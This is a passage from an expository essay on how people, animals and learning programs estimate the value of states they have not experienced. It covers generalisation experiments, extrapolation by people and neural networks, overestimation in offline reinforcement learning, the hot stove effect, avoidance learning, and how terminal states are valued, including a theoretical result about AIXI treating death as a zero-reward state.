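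Psychologists call this a *peak shift*, and likeness to two known cases is enough to explain it. Suppose the rewarded patch adds at most 10 to the value of nearby tilts and the unrewarded patch subtracts at most 6, with both effects fading along bell-shaped curves with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. At 39 degrees, the rewarded tilt, the total is 10 − 2.92 = 7.08. At 35 degrees, it is 9.23 − 1.67 = 7.56. The total is higher at 35 degrees because the amount added falls by only 0.77, while the amount subtracted falls by 1.25.

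This can't explain the monotonic curves in the flower experiment. Those participants never saw a flower they knew to be safe, so no second case could shift their ratings to one side. Their ratings also kept rising to the end of the range, whereas Kahnt and Tobler's participants responded less and less to tilts further out.

Kahnt and Tobler mainly wanted to know whether dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn about rewards, affects how widely people generalise. Everyone took a placebo before training. Before the test on the second day, 25 people took amisulpride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and 21 took another placebo. The drug group's responses formed a narrower curve with a sharper peak. In the researchers' model, the rewarded patch's effect on other tilts had a width of 17.6 with the drug and 24.6 without it. The model used bell-shaped curves, which fitted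 the responses better than the exponential curve of Shepard's law.

The drug didn't make people better at telling tilts apart in a separate test. It couldn't have affected their training either, since they took it a day later. It seems to have changed how far they applied what they already knew, which would mean that people decide how far to apply it at least partly when they meet the new case.

The statistical evidence is modest, because the groups differed significantly in the overall shape of the curve but not at any single tilt. The test also asked people to identify the earlier patches, so their answers reflect memory as well as expectation. If the finding holds, two people with identical experiences could give a new state different values because their brain chemistry differs, and they could not tell from those experiences who was right.

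### Searching a grid at different ages

When researchers set the value of every option, they can measure how well people use likeness to find the good ones. In *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of 281 people aged 5 to 55 in a version of the grid search described earlier, where neighbouring squares tend to give similar rewards. For each of the 25 choices in a round, a player can open a new square or return to one that has already given a high reward.

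The researchers used a Gaussian process model that estimates each square's reward and then scores the square as

score = estimated reward + β × uncertainty

where β (beta) is how much the player values trying uncertain squares. Suppose one square has an estimate of 30 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has an estimate of 25 with an uncertainty of 10. With β at 0.5, they score 31 and 30, so the player prefers the first. With β at 1, they score 32 and 35, and she prefers the second. The model also includes λ, the distance over which one result affects the estimates for other squares, and a setting for how randomly the player chooses.

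On average, λ increased until about age 13 and then levelled off, although the turning point could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 20. Five- and six-year-olds already did better than chance, but they kept opening new squares when they could have gone back to good ones, and their average reward fell towards the end of a round. People of all ages searched close by after a high reward and further away after a low one, and this difference was larger in older players.

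The researchers compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up, so the age groups may differ in other ways. Their model predicted young children's choices less well, perhaps because children try strategies that it leaves out. Adults' λ was smaller than the values computer programs found when searching for the best settings, yet adults earned about as many points. Giron and colleagues suggest that generalising further may take mental effort that brings little extra reward.

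### The grid search in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease damages the brain's dopamine system. In *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration*, Meder, Sterf and colleagues (2026) gave the grid search to 34 patients who had taken their usual dose of levodopa, a drug that treats the dopamine deficit, and to 34 who were about to take their next dose. They also tested a comparison group of 35 people of similar age with nerve damage outside the brain. The researchers told everyone that high rewards tended to cluster, and checked that they understood.

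Patients awaiting their next dose returned to a known square in 3 per cent of their choices, compared with 16 per cent for medicated patients and 26 per cent for the comparison group. The reward from the last square hardly affected how far they moved. In the model, their λ was smaller than the comparison group's, and their β was much larger than either other group's. Poor memory can't explain why they so rarely went back, because the earlier rewards stayed on the screen.

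These results fit Kahnt and Tobler's finding that people generalise less widely when dopamine has less effect, but they don't confirm it. Medicated and unmedicated patients did not differ significantly in λ, so the disease may reduce generalisation in some way that levodopa doesn't correct. The unmedicated patients had gone only about four hours without the drug, and the researchers did not test the same patients both with and without it. The medication had a much clearer effect on β than on λ.

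The grid leaves out much of what makes a real unexperienced state hard to value. The player can see all the squares from the start, knows that position matters, and can do no worse than earn few points. The flowers and striped patches varied along a single short dimension, and the worst outcome was an unpleasant noise. These experiments are good evidence of how people generalize value along a dimension they know about, but much weaker evidence of how they judge states that are new in many ways at once or that could do them serious harm.

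### Near in space or near in time

*Hippocampal spatio-predictive cognitive maps adaptively guide reward generalization* (Garvert, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) describes a more complicated experiment, in which people could generalise over two kinds of nearness. The 48 participants explored a round virtual arena with 12 hidden monsters, each of which appeared only when the player came close. People took different routes, so they met the monsters in different orders. Someone who mostly walked around the edge might rarely go straight from a monster there to a nearby one further in, so the two would be close in space but far apart in her experience.

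Two days later, participants chose between pairs of monsters to earn points. The researchers told them that monsters standing near each other were worth similar amounts. The order in which participants had met the monsters had no effect on the points. The background colour signalled which of two sets of point values applied, and in each set the researchers left out two monsters so that participants never learned what those monsters were worth. At the end, participants rated every monster, and they rated the missing ones worth 71 and 72 points above those worth 3 and 13.

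A Gaussian process model that combined both kinds of nearness best explained people's choices. It was the best model for an estimated 68 per cent of people, compared with 23 per cent for a model based only on location and 8 per cent for one based only on the route. Most participants relied more on the route at first and shifted towards location as they saw the monsters' rewards. Those who relied more on location made smaller errors about the missing monsters.

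The participants had therefore let an irrelevant relation affect their estimates, even though the researchers had told them which relation mattered. But the two kinds of nearness overlapped on most people's routes, so their effects are hard to separate. A single mental map of the arena, distorted by the route, might explain the choices equally well.

For monsters people had been able to choose, their final ratings most closely matched a simple memory of the rewards each had given. They seem to have generalised only where they had no direct experience. Brain scans suggested that the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, represented both kinds of nearness. People whose hippocampus represented location more strongly also judged the missing monsters more accurately. This is only a correlation, but Kahnt and Tobler had found that amisulpride reduced generalisation-related activity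 in the same region.

### Reusing an old plan

Someone facing a new task can also reuse a plan that worked before. *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (Tomov, Schulz and Gershman, 2021) studied this with a task in which people made two choices in a row to reach outcomes with several features, and the value of each feature kept changing. It compared people's choices with those of two algorithms, one that applies earlier plans to new goals and one that learns a general way to estimate value across tasks.

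The first algorithm remembers how much of each feature its earlier plans produced. When the goal changes, it works out what each of those plans would be worth now and uses the best one, a method called *generalised policy improvement*. Suppose a walker can take three paths:

| Path | Views | Shade | Value if views and shade count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Woods | 1 | 8 | 9 |
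| Lakeside | 6 | 6 | 12 |

On cool days she has cared only about views, so she has taken the ridge path. On hot days she has cared only about shade, so she has walked through the woods. On a mild day she cares about both equally. If she considers only her two usual walks, she gets 9, but if she plans afresh, she will choose the lakeside path and get 12. Choosing between her usual walks works better when the new goal is close to an old one. If shade counts only a fifth as much as views, the ridge path is worth 8.2 and the lakeside path 7.2, so the ridge path is still the best choice.

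According to *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, people tend to solve new tasks by reusing solutions from earlier ones, and generalised policy improvement predicts how they do it when the tasks share an environment. This kind of transfer depends on knowing what each plan leads to. The walker can revalue the paths when her preferences change because she knows each one's shade and views. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child might also expect her preferences to change, but she would have to estimate what life with the child would involve as well.

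### Carrying over a whole situation or its parts

Franklin and Frank, in *Generalizing to generalize* (2020), tested when people carry over a whole situation and when they carry over its parts separately. A pianist who takes up the guitar, for example, can play songs she already knows but has to learn new finger movements. If she could carry over her piano playing only as a whole, she could not reuse the songs, because the movements are different.

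Participants moved a circle around a six-by-six grid to reach one of several lettered goals. The colour of the circle and goals indicated the context. In each context, participants had to learn which goal gave a reward and which keys moved the circle in which direction. Some contexts had the same keys or the same rewarded goal, but the researchers did not tell participants that they could apply what they learned in one context to another.

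Suppose that in three colours the keys work one way and goal A gives the reward, while in a fourth colour the keys work another way and goal B gives the reward. In a new colour, the player finds that the keys work as they did in the fourth. If she carries over whole situations, she will expect goal B to give the reward. If she carries over the keys and the goals separately, she will expect goal A to give it, because it has done so in more colours.

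A player who treats keys and goals separately ignores useful information if certain keys reliably go with certain goals. But if the pairing is weak or hard to discover, she may do better this way, because she can learn about the goals from every context, not just those with the same keys.

In three experiments, Franklin and Frank varied how much the keys revealed about the goal. Players tended to carry over the whole situation if keys and goals had gone together during training, and its parts separately if they hadn't. When the evidence was less clear, they did some of both. No fixed strategy explained all the results, but the players' behaviour fitted a model that shifts between the two strategies according to how useful each has been.

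The players could learn from several contexts whether the parts belonged together, which the traveller can't do from her single stay abroad.

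## How far beyond experience an estimate holds

A traveller who has enjoyed stays abroad of one month and three months can judge a two-month stay by *interpolation*, estimating within the range of her experience. To judge thirty years abroad, she has to use *extrapolation*, estimating outside that range. Extrapolation is usually riskier, but the risk may not be visible in the estimate itself.

### Estimates far from any known state

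In the earlier example of averaging by similarity, moving the new state 10 units farther from all three known states left the estimate at 7.1. The total weight fell from 1.02 to about 0.00005, which would have warned anyone who checked it, but the estimate alone doesn't show the drop.

A bell-shaped kernel can make this worse, because the estimate can become more extreme as the evidence weakens. Here the average rises from 7.5 to almost exactly 10 after the move, because the nearest known state, worth 10, now gets nearly all the weight.

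Gaussian process regression would instead return to its default and report high uncertainty, as it did earlier at much shorter distances.

That is safer, but it discards any trend. Suppose someone values walks of one, two and three hours at 2, 4 and 6. The table shows three methods' estimates for longer walks. The average uses weights of e^(−distance), with distance in hours. The Gaussian process has λ = 1 and a default of 0, give or take 10.

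| Length of walk | Weighted average | Gaussian process, with standard deviation | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.2 | 3.7 ± 7.2 | 8 |
| 5 hours | 5.2 | 0.8 ± 9.9 | 10 |
| 6 hours | 5.2 | 0.1 ± 10.0 | 12 |
| 12 hours | 5.2 | 0.0 ± 10.0 | 24 |

The average can never exceed 6, the highest value she has experienced, however steadily her enjoyment has been rising. The Gaussian process values a four-hour walk below a three-hour one, although nothing in her experience suggests this. The straight line follows the trend, but it values a twelve-hour walk at 24, when she would probably be exhausted by then. All three methods fit her experience reasonably well up to three hours, so she can't use that experience to choose between them for longer walks.

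Most people would probably expect the four-hour walk to be worth more than 6. Lucas and Xing note that Gaussian processes with standard kernels extrapolate poorly on problems that people find trivial. A linear kernel would follow the trend in the walks, but it would also give the twelve-hour walk a high value.

### How people continue a curve

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) studied how people extrapolate by teaching 108 undergraduates how much arousal different doses of an unknown substance caused. On each of 200 trials, a student saw a dose, predicted the arousal by adjusting the length of a bar, and then saw the correct answer. The scale of doses ran from 0 to 100, but the training doses all lay between 30 and 70. The students then predicted the arousal for 45 new doses without feedback, including 30 outside the training range.

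For one group, arousal rose with dose in a straight line. For another, it rose along a curve that gradually levelled off. For the third, it rose and then fell:

arousal = 210 − (dose − 50)² / 12

Within the training range, students were off by an average of 3.2 points on a 250-point scale, almost as accurate as at the end of training. Outside it, they gave answers well beyond any they had learned, usually in the right direction, but with larger errors.

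The third group shows this kind of error most clearly. In training, the correct answers lay between about 177 and 210. The true curve falls to about 2 at both ends of the scale. Of the 36 students in this group, 29 extrapolated in both directions, and on average they predicted 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end. A straight line continuing the curve's slope from the edge of the training range would reach about 77. These students had learned a curve, but outside the training range their average answers were much closer to a straight line than to the true curve.

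DeLosh and colleagues compared several explanations. A model that relied only on similarity to remembered doses could not produce answers far enough outside the learned range, whatever its settings. Models in which students learned one formula for the whole scale also failed. For example, a student who had learned the correct straight line should have been as accurate outside the range as inside it, but students taught a straight line gave answers that were too low at both ends.

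The most successful model combined the two ideas. It finds the remembered dose most like the new one and then adjusts its answer by the slope between neighbouring doses:

estimate = answer for the nearest dose + slope × distance from that dose

For the four-hour walk, the most similar memory is the three-hour walk, worth 6, and the slope is 2 per hour, so the estimate is 8. The model can also explain why the straight-line group's answers were too low. In the model, the answer for each dose starts at zero and rises towards the correct one with practice, including practice on neighbouring doses. The outermost training doses have neighbours on only one side, so their answers stay slightly too low, and so do the answers extended from them. The model fitted that group's answers for low doses less well than the rest.

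A second experiment, with 24 students, replaced the drug with a plant hormone. The researchers told the students to learn each pair of numbers and didn't mention any relationship between hormone and height. The students extrapolated in almost the same way, so the instructions can't explain the result.

Other research suggests memory is partly responsible. *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning* (2023) notes that people often extrapolate in straight lines even when they have learned that the relationship is curved. But according to *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, this tendency is strong when people see examples one at a time and weaker when they see all the data at once, as on a scatter plot. Someone judging an unfamiliar state usually has to rely on experiences that came one at a time, often years apart, so her tendency to extrapolate in straight lines is probably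 strong.

In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, people tended to return to what they believed before the experiment when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the training examples very well. A Gaussian process also returns to a default, but a person's default can be a whole theory of how two things are related.

People also differ in how they extrapolate. Two students in DeLosh and colleagues' third group never went beyond the answers they had learned, and gave roughly the same answers for doses outside the range as for doses at its edge. *Function estimation* reports that such differences seem stable, and that they predict whether someone will rely on rules or on remembered examples when sorting things into categories.

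*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes a test that separates people by how they extrapolate. During training, the inputs run from 80 to 120, and the correct output falls until 100 and then rises, forming a V. The test inputs run from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150. Some people continue the arms of the V upwards, others repeat outputs they know, and others expect the line to keep zigzagging. They may all have been equally accurate within the training range, so we can't use their accuracy there to judge whose guesses to trust outside it.

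The habit of drawing straight lines may still be sensible on average. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) tested a model trained on problems meant to resemble those people meet in real life. One comparison used data from people who had drawn the curve they thought lay behind each of 24 scatter plots. In one condition, the points filled only the middle 40 per cent of the plot, so people had to extrapolate on both sides. The model matched their curves more closely than a model not trained on realistic problems, both between the points and beyond them. If people extrapolate in a way that suits the relationships they usually meet, they will do well with similar ones, but this is no reason to expect the habit to work for a state unlike anything they know.

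The same point follows more generally from a theorem about learning. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) explains that no learning method is better than any other on average if any function could have produced the data. Each method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some functions over others, and does well on the functions it favours. A learner extrapolates well when its bias suits the environment, either by chance or because someone chose the bias using knowledge of the environment.

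### How neural networks continue a curve

The bias of an artificial neural network depends partly on the units from which it is made. A common type, the *rectified linear unit* or ReLU, gives an output of 0 until its input passes a threshold, and after that its output rises in a straight line. A network adds up many of these units, so it can approximate a curve with short straight segments. Three units are enough to show what happens beyond the data:

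f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 × max(0, x − 1) + 2 × max(0, x − 2)

This function gives 0, 1, 4 and 9 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it equals x² at all four points. But its last bend is at x = 2, after which it rises by 5 for each unit of x. At x = 4 it gives 14 instead of 16, and at x = 10 it gives 44 instead of 100. Adding units would improve the fit between 0 and 3. It would not help at 10 unless some of the new bends were further out, and nothing in the data would lead training to put them there.

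*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) analyses how networks trained in the usual way, by small repeated corrections, behave outside their training range. The output of a basic network of ReLU units soon approaches a straight line in every direction from the origin, the point where all inputs are zero, so the network gets most curved relationships wrong. It can learn to extrapolate a straight-line relationship correctly if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. If one feature never changed in the training states, the network would have no data from which to learn that feature's effect.

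Other units continue the same data differently. A network of units that level off at high and low inputs must eventually level off too. A network of units that square their input can continue a parabola correctly. In each case, the shape outside the range of the data comes from the designer's choice of unit, not from the true values of the states there, because the network received no data about them.

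A designer who understands the problem can use this. To find the shortest travel time to a town, for example, one can add the time needed to reach each neighbouring town to the time for the last leg from there, then take the smallest total. A network with "take the smallest" built in needs to learn only the addition, which is linear, and can then handle much larger maps than those in its training. A network that sums over neighbours instead must learn to pick out the smallest, which isn't linear, and it fails on larger maps. The paper argues that graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points in this way, extrapolate well when their design already contains the non-linear part of the problem. This supports the stricter view of analogy, since success depends on knowing the relation that produces the outcome.

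The difficulty remains in newer models. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) tested models on five families of functions, using settings outside the training range. Models that predicted the answer directly missed the curvature of quadratic and cubic functions and underestimated the trend in rising waves. The paper's proposed method, which works by analogy, did better. It starts from a known task and learns how to transform that task's answer to fit a new one. For a rising wave, it can copy the wave from the known task and has to learn only a linear shift. But it still assumes that differences between tasks have the same effect outside the training range as inside it.

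### Why untried actions look too good

An unreliable estimate does the most harm when a learner uses it to choose. Reinforcement learning programs usually estimate a value, written Q(s, a), for each action in each state and pick the action with the highest estimate. In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program learns these values from a fixed record of past experience, such as the treatments doctors gave to patients, and can't try actions itself. The estimates are least reliable for actions that the record doesn't contain.

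Suppose a learner must choose one of ten unopened doors, each hiding something worth 0. Its estimate for each door has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no single estimate is biased. But the learner picks the door with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54. On average, the door it picks is therefore worth about 1.54 less than it estimated.

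This gets worse with more doors, as the expected highest error rises from about 0.56 for two doors to 2.5 for a hundred. It would be smaller if the errors tended to rise and fall together, as they may when the doors look alike, and zero if every door had the same error.

If we add an eleventh door that the learner has opened many times and knows to be worth 1, the learner will choose it only when none of the other ten has an error above 1, which happens about 18 per cent of the time. The other 82 per cent of the time, it chooses a worthless door.

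*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that even with a simple table of values, a program may select an untried action because its starting entry, which has never been updated, happens to be high. A neural network instead extrapolates a value for the untried action. If the record is fixed, nothing corrects the value in either case.

### How the error spreads to familiar states

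An error about an untried action can also spoil the estimates for actions the learner knows well. In *Q-learning*, a standard method that Jensen describes, the program moves its estimate for an action towards

r + γ × (the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state)

where r is the reward it received. It doesn't matter whether anyone has tried the action with the highest estimate.

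Suppose a long, empty corridor leads to the room with the ten unopened doors. The record contains many walks along the corridor, none of which brought any reward. The room seems to be worth 1.54, so with γ = 0.9, the last step of the corridor seems to be worth 1.39, the step before it 1.25, and so on. All these values should be 0. Recording more walks would only bring the estimate for the last step closer to 1.39.

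If every door leads to another room with ten unopened doors, the errors build up. Each room's overestimate is, on average, 1.54 plus nine tenths of the next room's, so the total approaches 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or 15.4. *SMAC* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which overestimated actions raise the targets the program learns from, and the higher values then lead it to favour more bad actions.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*. They trained a standard algorithm to make a simulated one-legged robot hop, using records of a million steps made by another agent. In one test, the other agent had acted with a lot of deliberate randomness, so the record was varied. In another, it was already an expert. The new agent did much worse than the recorded agent in both tests. With the expert's record,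 it soon learned to take actions that the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value.

In a third test, the most revealing, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same record at the same time, but only one chose the recorded actions. The other did much worse in every trial. The first agent could correct an overestimate by trying the action and getting a disappointing result, while the second had no way to test its own overestimates. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness in several Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the player whose games they had learned from.

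### Staying near the data

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, *batch-constrained Q-learning*, keeps the program close to actions in the record. It trains one network to suggest such actions and a second to adjust them slightly, and the program picks the one with the highest estimated value. Two more networks estimate values, and the method uses the lower of their estimates when it updates, which penalises unfamiliar states. In the room with eleven doors, a program limited to recorded actions would always take the familiar door and get 1.

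The researchers proved that in a simplified setting, with a finite number of states and no randomness in what each action leads to, this approach does at least as well as whoever made the record. The proof covers only starting points that appear in the record. It also doesn't guarantee that the program will find the best possible action, which perhaps nobody has tried.

Two years later, Kumar and colleagues introduced *conservative Q-learning*, which leaves every action available but lowers the estimates for unfamiliar ones. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the method samples a broad range of actions, including random ones, and pushes their estimates down while keeping those of recorded actions high. In simplified form, the program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

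prediction error + α × (average Q of sampled actions − average Q of recorded actions)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty and often lies between 1 and 10. The first average lowers the estimates of actions in the sample, and the second raises the estimates of actions in the record. An action that appears only in the sample gets no such increase, so it is less likely to end up with the highest estimate.

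A related approach subtracts an explicit penalty for uncertainty:

pessimistic Q = estimated Q − Γ

where Γ (capital gamma) is large for actions with little data and small for actions with a lot. If the learner subtracts 2 from its estimate for each unopened door, a door now needs an error above 3 to beat the familiar one. The chance that any of the ten does so falls from 82 per cent to about 1 per cent. The survey for economists points out a theoretical advantage as well. For the method to find a good policy, the record has to cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit, but it doesn't have to cover everything else.

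A penalty like this works only if the learner can tell which states are unfamiliar. The patient who judged treatments by how they felt would apply no penalty to the useless treatment, because it felt the same as one she had already had.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes overestimation as hard to solve when a program can't collect new data. It tries to reduce overestimation by choosing actions with less uncertain values when the program updates its estimates. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats errors about unseen actions as a main difficulty, and uses Kumar and colleagues' penalty as one of its reference points.

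### The price of pessimism

Pessimism keeps a learner from choosing bad actions that look good, but also from choosing good actions that nobody has tried. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts this as part of the method, which steers away from states with little data even if their true value is high. Suppose the familiar door is worth 1 and one of the ten unopened doors is really worth 2. With a penalty of 2, the unopened door's estimate averages 0 and exceeds 1 only 16 per cent of the time, so the learner would usually choose the familiar door.

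Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether this trade-off is always worthwhile. They begin with a choice between two slot machines. In the recorded plays, the first machine pays out half the time, and the second is never played. They trained a group of models on this record. The models' predictions were similar for the first machine but varied widely for the second, where the uncertainty was about ten times as high. A program with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first machine, however good the second is.

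Their alternative is a *Bayesian* program, which chooses the plan that does best on average across many possible versions of the environment that fit the record. Such a plan can include trying the second machine for a while and then staying with whichever is better. This program did clearly better than the pessimistic one when the second machine was better, and slightly worse when the second machine was worse, because it wasted some plays testing that machine.

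An example shows why the gains can outweigh the losses. Suppose the second machine pays out either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, with equal probability, and the player has 100 plays. A pessimist plays only the first machine and expects 50 wins. Someone who tries the second machine ten times can almost always tell which kind it is. If it is the good kind, she stays with it and expects about 90 wins. If it is the bad kind, she switches to the first machine and expects about 46 wins, 1 from the ten trials and 45 from the rest, so her average across the two cases is about 68.

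Without the penalty, the program must control overestimation another way. Ni and colleagues use the group of models to simulate a long series of steps and add up the predicted rewards. The program uses its stored value estimate only at the end, where discounting reduces its weight. With γ at 0.99, a stored estimate that is 15 too high adds 14.9 to the total after one step, 7.9 after 64 steps and 0.1 after 512.

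The models can be wrong too, and their errors tend to grow with each imagined step. The program therefore ends an imagined sequence when the models' predictions differ too much. It uses uncertainty to decide how far ahead to look, rather than to lower the values of the states it reaches. Its imagined sequences usually ran for 64 to 512 steps, and versions that looked only a few steps ahead badly overestimated values.

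The method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods across 33 sets of recorded data, and achieved the best results so far on seven of those sets. On the realistic tasks, it did best with records of poor behaviour and with records of middling behaviour that covered a moderate range of actions. This makes sense, because a learner loses little by staying close to a record of good behaviour but has to try something else to improve on a record that contains only poor choices.

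The gain in the slot-machine example depends on being able to play again. If the player had only one play, the second machine would give her an even chance of winning, the same as the first. She must also be able to afford the trials, which in this example can lose her a few plays at worst. If she could enter a state only once and couldn't leave it, she would get no benefit from learning what it is like, and she would have to choose using her initial estimate.

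## Estimates that experience never corrects

A wrong analogy usually does little harm if the learner then visits the target, because her next estimate will be better. But experience can't correct the estimate if it is so low that she never tries the target, or if entering the target ends her chance to learn.

### The hot stove effect

A cat that has sat on a hot stove lid may never go near one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and proposed it as a new explanation for why people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change.

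Suppose one option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, an average of +1, and the alternative always pays 0. A learner tracks the risky option's average payoff and drops the option for good as soon as that average is negative. Half of all such learners get −1 on the first try and abandon the better option immediately. Those who get +3 first overestimate the option by as much as the others underestimate it, but they keep trying it, and most of their averages settle near +1. Only about 9 per cent of them ever lose often enough to drop it.

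In the long run, about 54 per cent of learners abandon the option. The learners' final estimates average about −0.05, although the true value is +1. If each learner had to try the option four times before judging it, only about 22 per cent would ever abandon it.

The offline programs described earlier made the opposite error, overestimating actions they couldn't try. A learner who can act on her estimates corrects the ones that are too high but keeps the ones that are too low.

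The bias can also arise when learners try an option less often after a poor start without giving it up completely, a case Denrell (2020) considers in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Suppose the option's payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner takes two draws, then ten more if those two average above zero but only one more if they average below it. Learners whose first two draws average +1 will end, on average, at about 0.17, because ten new draws dilute the early luck. Those whose first two average −1 will end, on average, at about −0.67, because they take only one more. Across all learners, the final average is −0.14, and 59 per cent finish below zero.

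Better statistical reasoning only partly solves this. A Bayesian learner, who correctly combines each result with what she knew beforehand, has no bias on average. But Denrell proves that if payoffs and prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, and good early results lead to larger samples, more than half of such learners still end up with estimates below the average for options of that kind. The minority with estimates above the average are further from it.

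*Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the research, reports that managers with certain adverse experiences later borrowed and invested less. It also describes people who underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who wrongly believes strangers will cheat her avoids dealing with them, so she never sees the evidence that would change her mind.

Missing information can't be the only reason people are slow to notice that an option has improved. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* tested this with options that improved or worsened over time. When people saw only the results of their own choices, they picked the better option 44 per cent of the time after an improvement and 67 per cent after a decline. When they also saw what the other option would have paid, the figures were 52 and 64 per cent. The extra information roughly halved the gap.

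Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, examined whether false beliefs last longer when people are trying to avoid losses. They ran two experiments, each with about 300 people, using two bags that held the same mixture of coloured balls. Participants first watched 12 draws from one bag and 4 from the other. In both sets of draws, three quarters of the balls were the same colour, but people came to associate that colour with the bag they had seen more often. They then made 84 choices of their own. In one experiment, one colour won points and the other had no effect. In the other experiment, one colour lost points.

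The false belief had faded by the end when people could win points, and also when they could lose points and losses were common. When losses were rare, people still thought the bags differed by about 7 percentage points. Someone who seldom loses has little reason to test the other bag. But the corresponding difference when wins were common was 4 percentage points, and the gap between 4 and 7 could be due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that losses in particular preserve false beliefs.

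### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

Animals can keep avoiding a danger long after it has gone. *Avoidance learning*, a review of theories and experiments, describes how Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had come before a shock. The researchers then turned the shock device off for good and played the buzzer repeatedly. This procedure normally reduces fear, but the dogs continued to jump long after the shocks had ended.

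A dog that always jumps in time gets the same result whether the shock device is on or off. Suppose it estimates the value of staying put at −10 and jumping has a value of −1, so it jumps as long as staying seems worse than −1. After the shocks stop, each time it fails to jump it receives no shock, and its estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 0. This has to happen 22 times to bring the estimate above −1, which takes about 440 trials if the dog fails to jump one time in 20, or 22 trials if someone blocks its way out.

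*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes a similar slow decline in rodents. The animals had received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light came on. Researchers then opened an escape route and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the animals escaped faster and faster from a place that was now harmless. They kept escaping for many more trials, but after about 270 they were staying past the time when the shock used to arrive.

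However, missing information doesn't explain every uncorrected estimate. Solomon's dogs had heard the buzzer without a shock and still jumped. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes a strain of rats that avoid shocks almost perfectly. Some of these rats avoided less by the end of a session without shocks but avoided again on the first trial of the next session, so the correction didn't last even though they had experienced the safe state.

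Therapists treat anxious patients by keeping them in a feared situation until they learn that it is safe. This may work less well the longer a patient has avoided the situation. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned to avoid a shock by climbing onto a platform when a tone sounded. Researchers then blocked the platform and played the tone without shocks for four days. Rats that had trained for 20 days remained much more fearful than rats that had trained for 8.

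Longer training also gave the rats more experience of the tone as a threat, so avoidance itself may not be the cause. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* separated the effects of avoidance and experience by comparing rats that could avoid shocks with partners that could not control theirs. In three experiments, both groups lost their fear to a similar extent when the shocks stopped. Past avoidance of something doesn't seem to prevent an animal from learning that it is safe, provided the animal later encounters it without harm.

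### Why the end is worth zero

A learner can't correct its estimate of a terminal state even by entering it, because it learns nothing more afterwards. The designer therefore has to supply the value, usually 0. The learner can learn the values of states that lead to the terminal state, but those values depend on the designer's choice.

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Continuing forever is worth −10 and ending is worth 0, so the learner should end as soon as it can. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, continuing forever is worth +10 and ending is still worth 0.

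| Reward for each step | Reward for each step after the end | Value of going on for ever | Value of ending now |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| +1 | +2 | +10 | +20 |

In a problem that never ends, adding 2 to every reward would raise every value by 20 and leave every choice unchanged. When the learner can end the process, the addition changes the choice unless 2 is also added for every step that would have followed, as in the last row. The learner never experiences those steps, so its experience gives no basis for choosing between the rows.

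Designers often give a program a small penalty for each step so that it finishes quickly, but this can backfire. Suppose a goal worth 5 is ten steps away, each step carries a penalty of 1, and a pit beside the program ends the attempt at once. Heading for the goal is worth about −4.8, so the pit is the better choice. If the penalty is 0.1 a step, heading for the goal is worth about 1.1, and the program should keep going.

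### Agents that seek or avoid death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove results of this kind for a family of theoretical agents. The best known of these agents is AIXI, which can learn any environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculations it requires.

AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will perceive next, and these can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, which means perceiving nothing more and taking no more actions. If it gives one possible perception a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, it estimates a 10 per cent chance of death at that step.

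They then show that an agent that maximises value treats death in this sense exactly like entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. Nobody has to write that zero into the program, because a future in which the agent perceives nothing adds nothing to its expected rewards.

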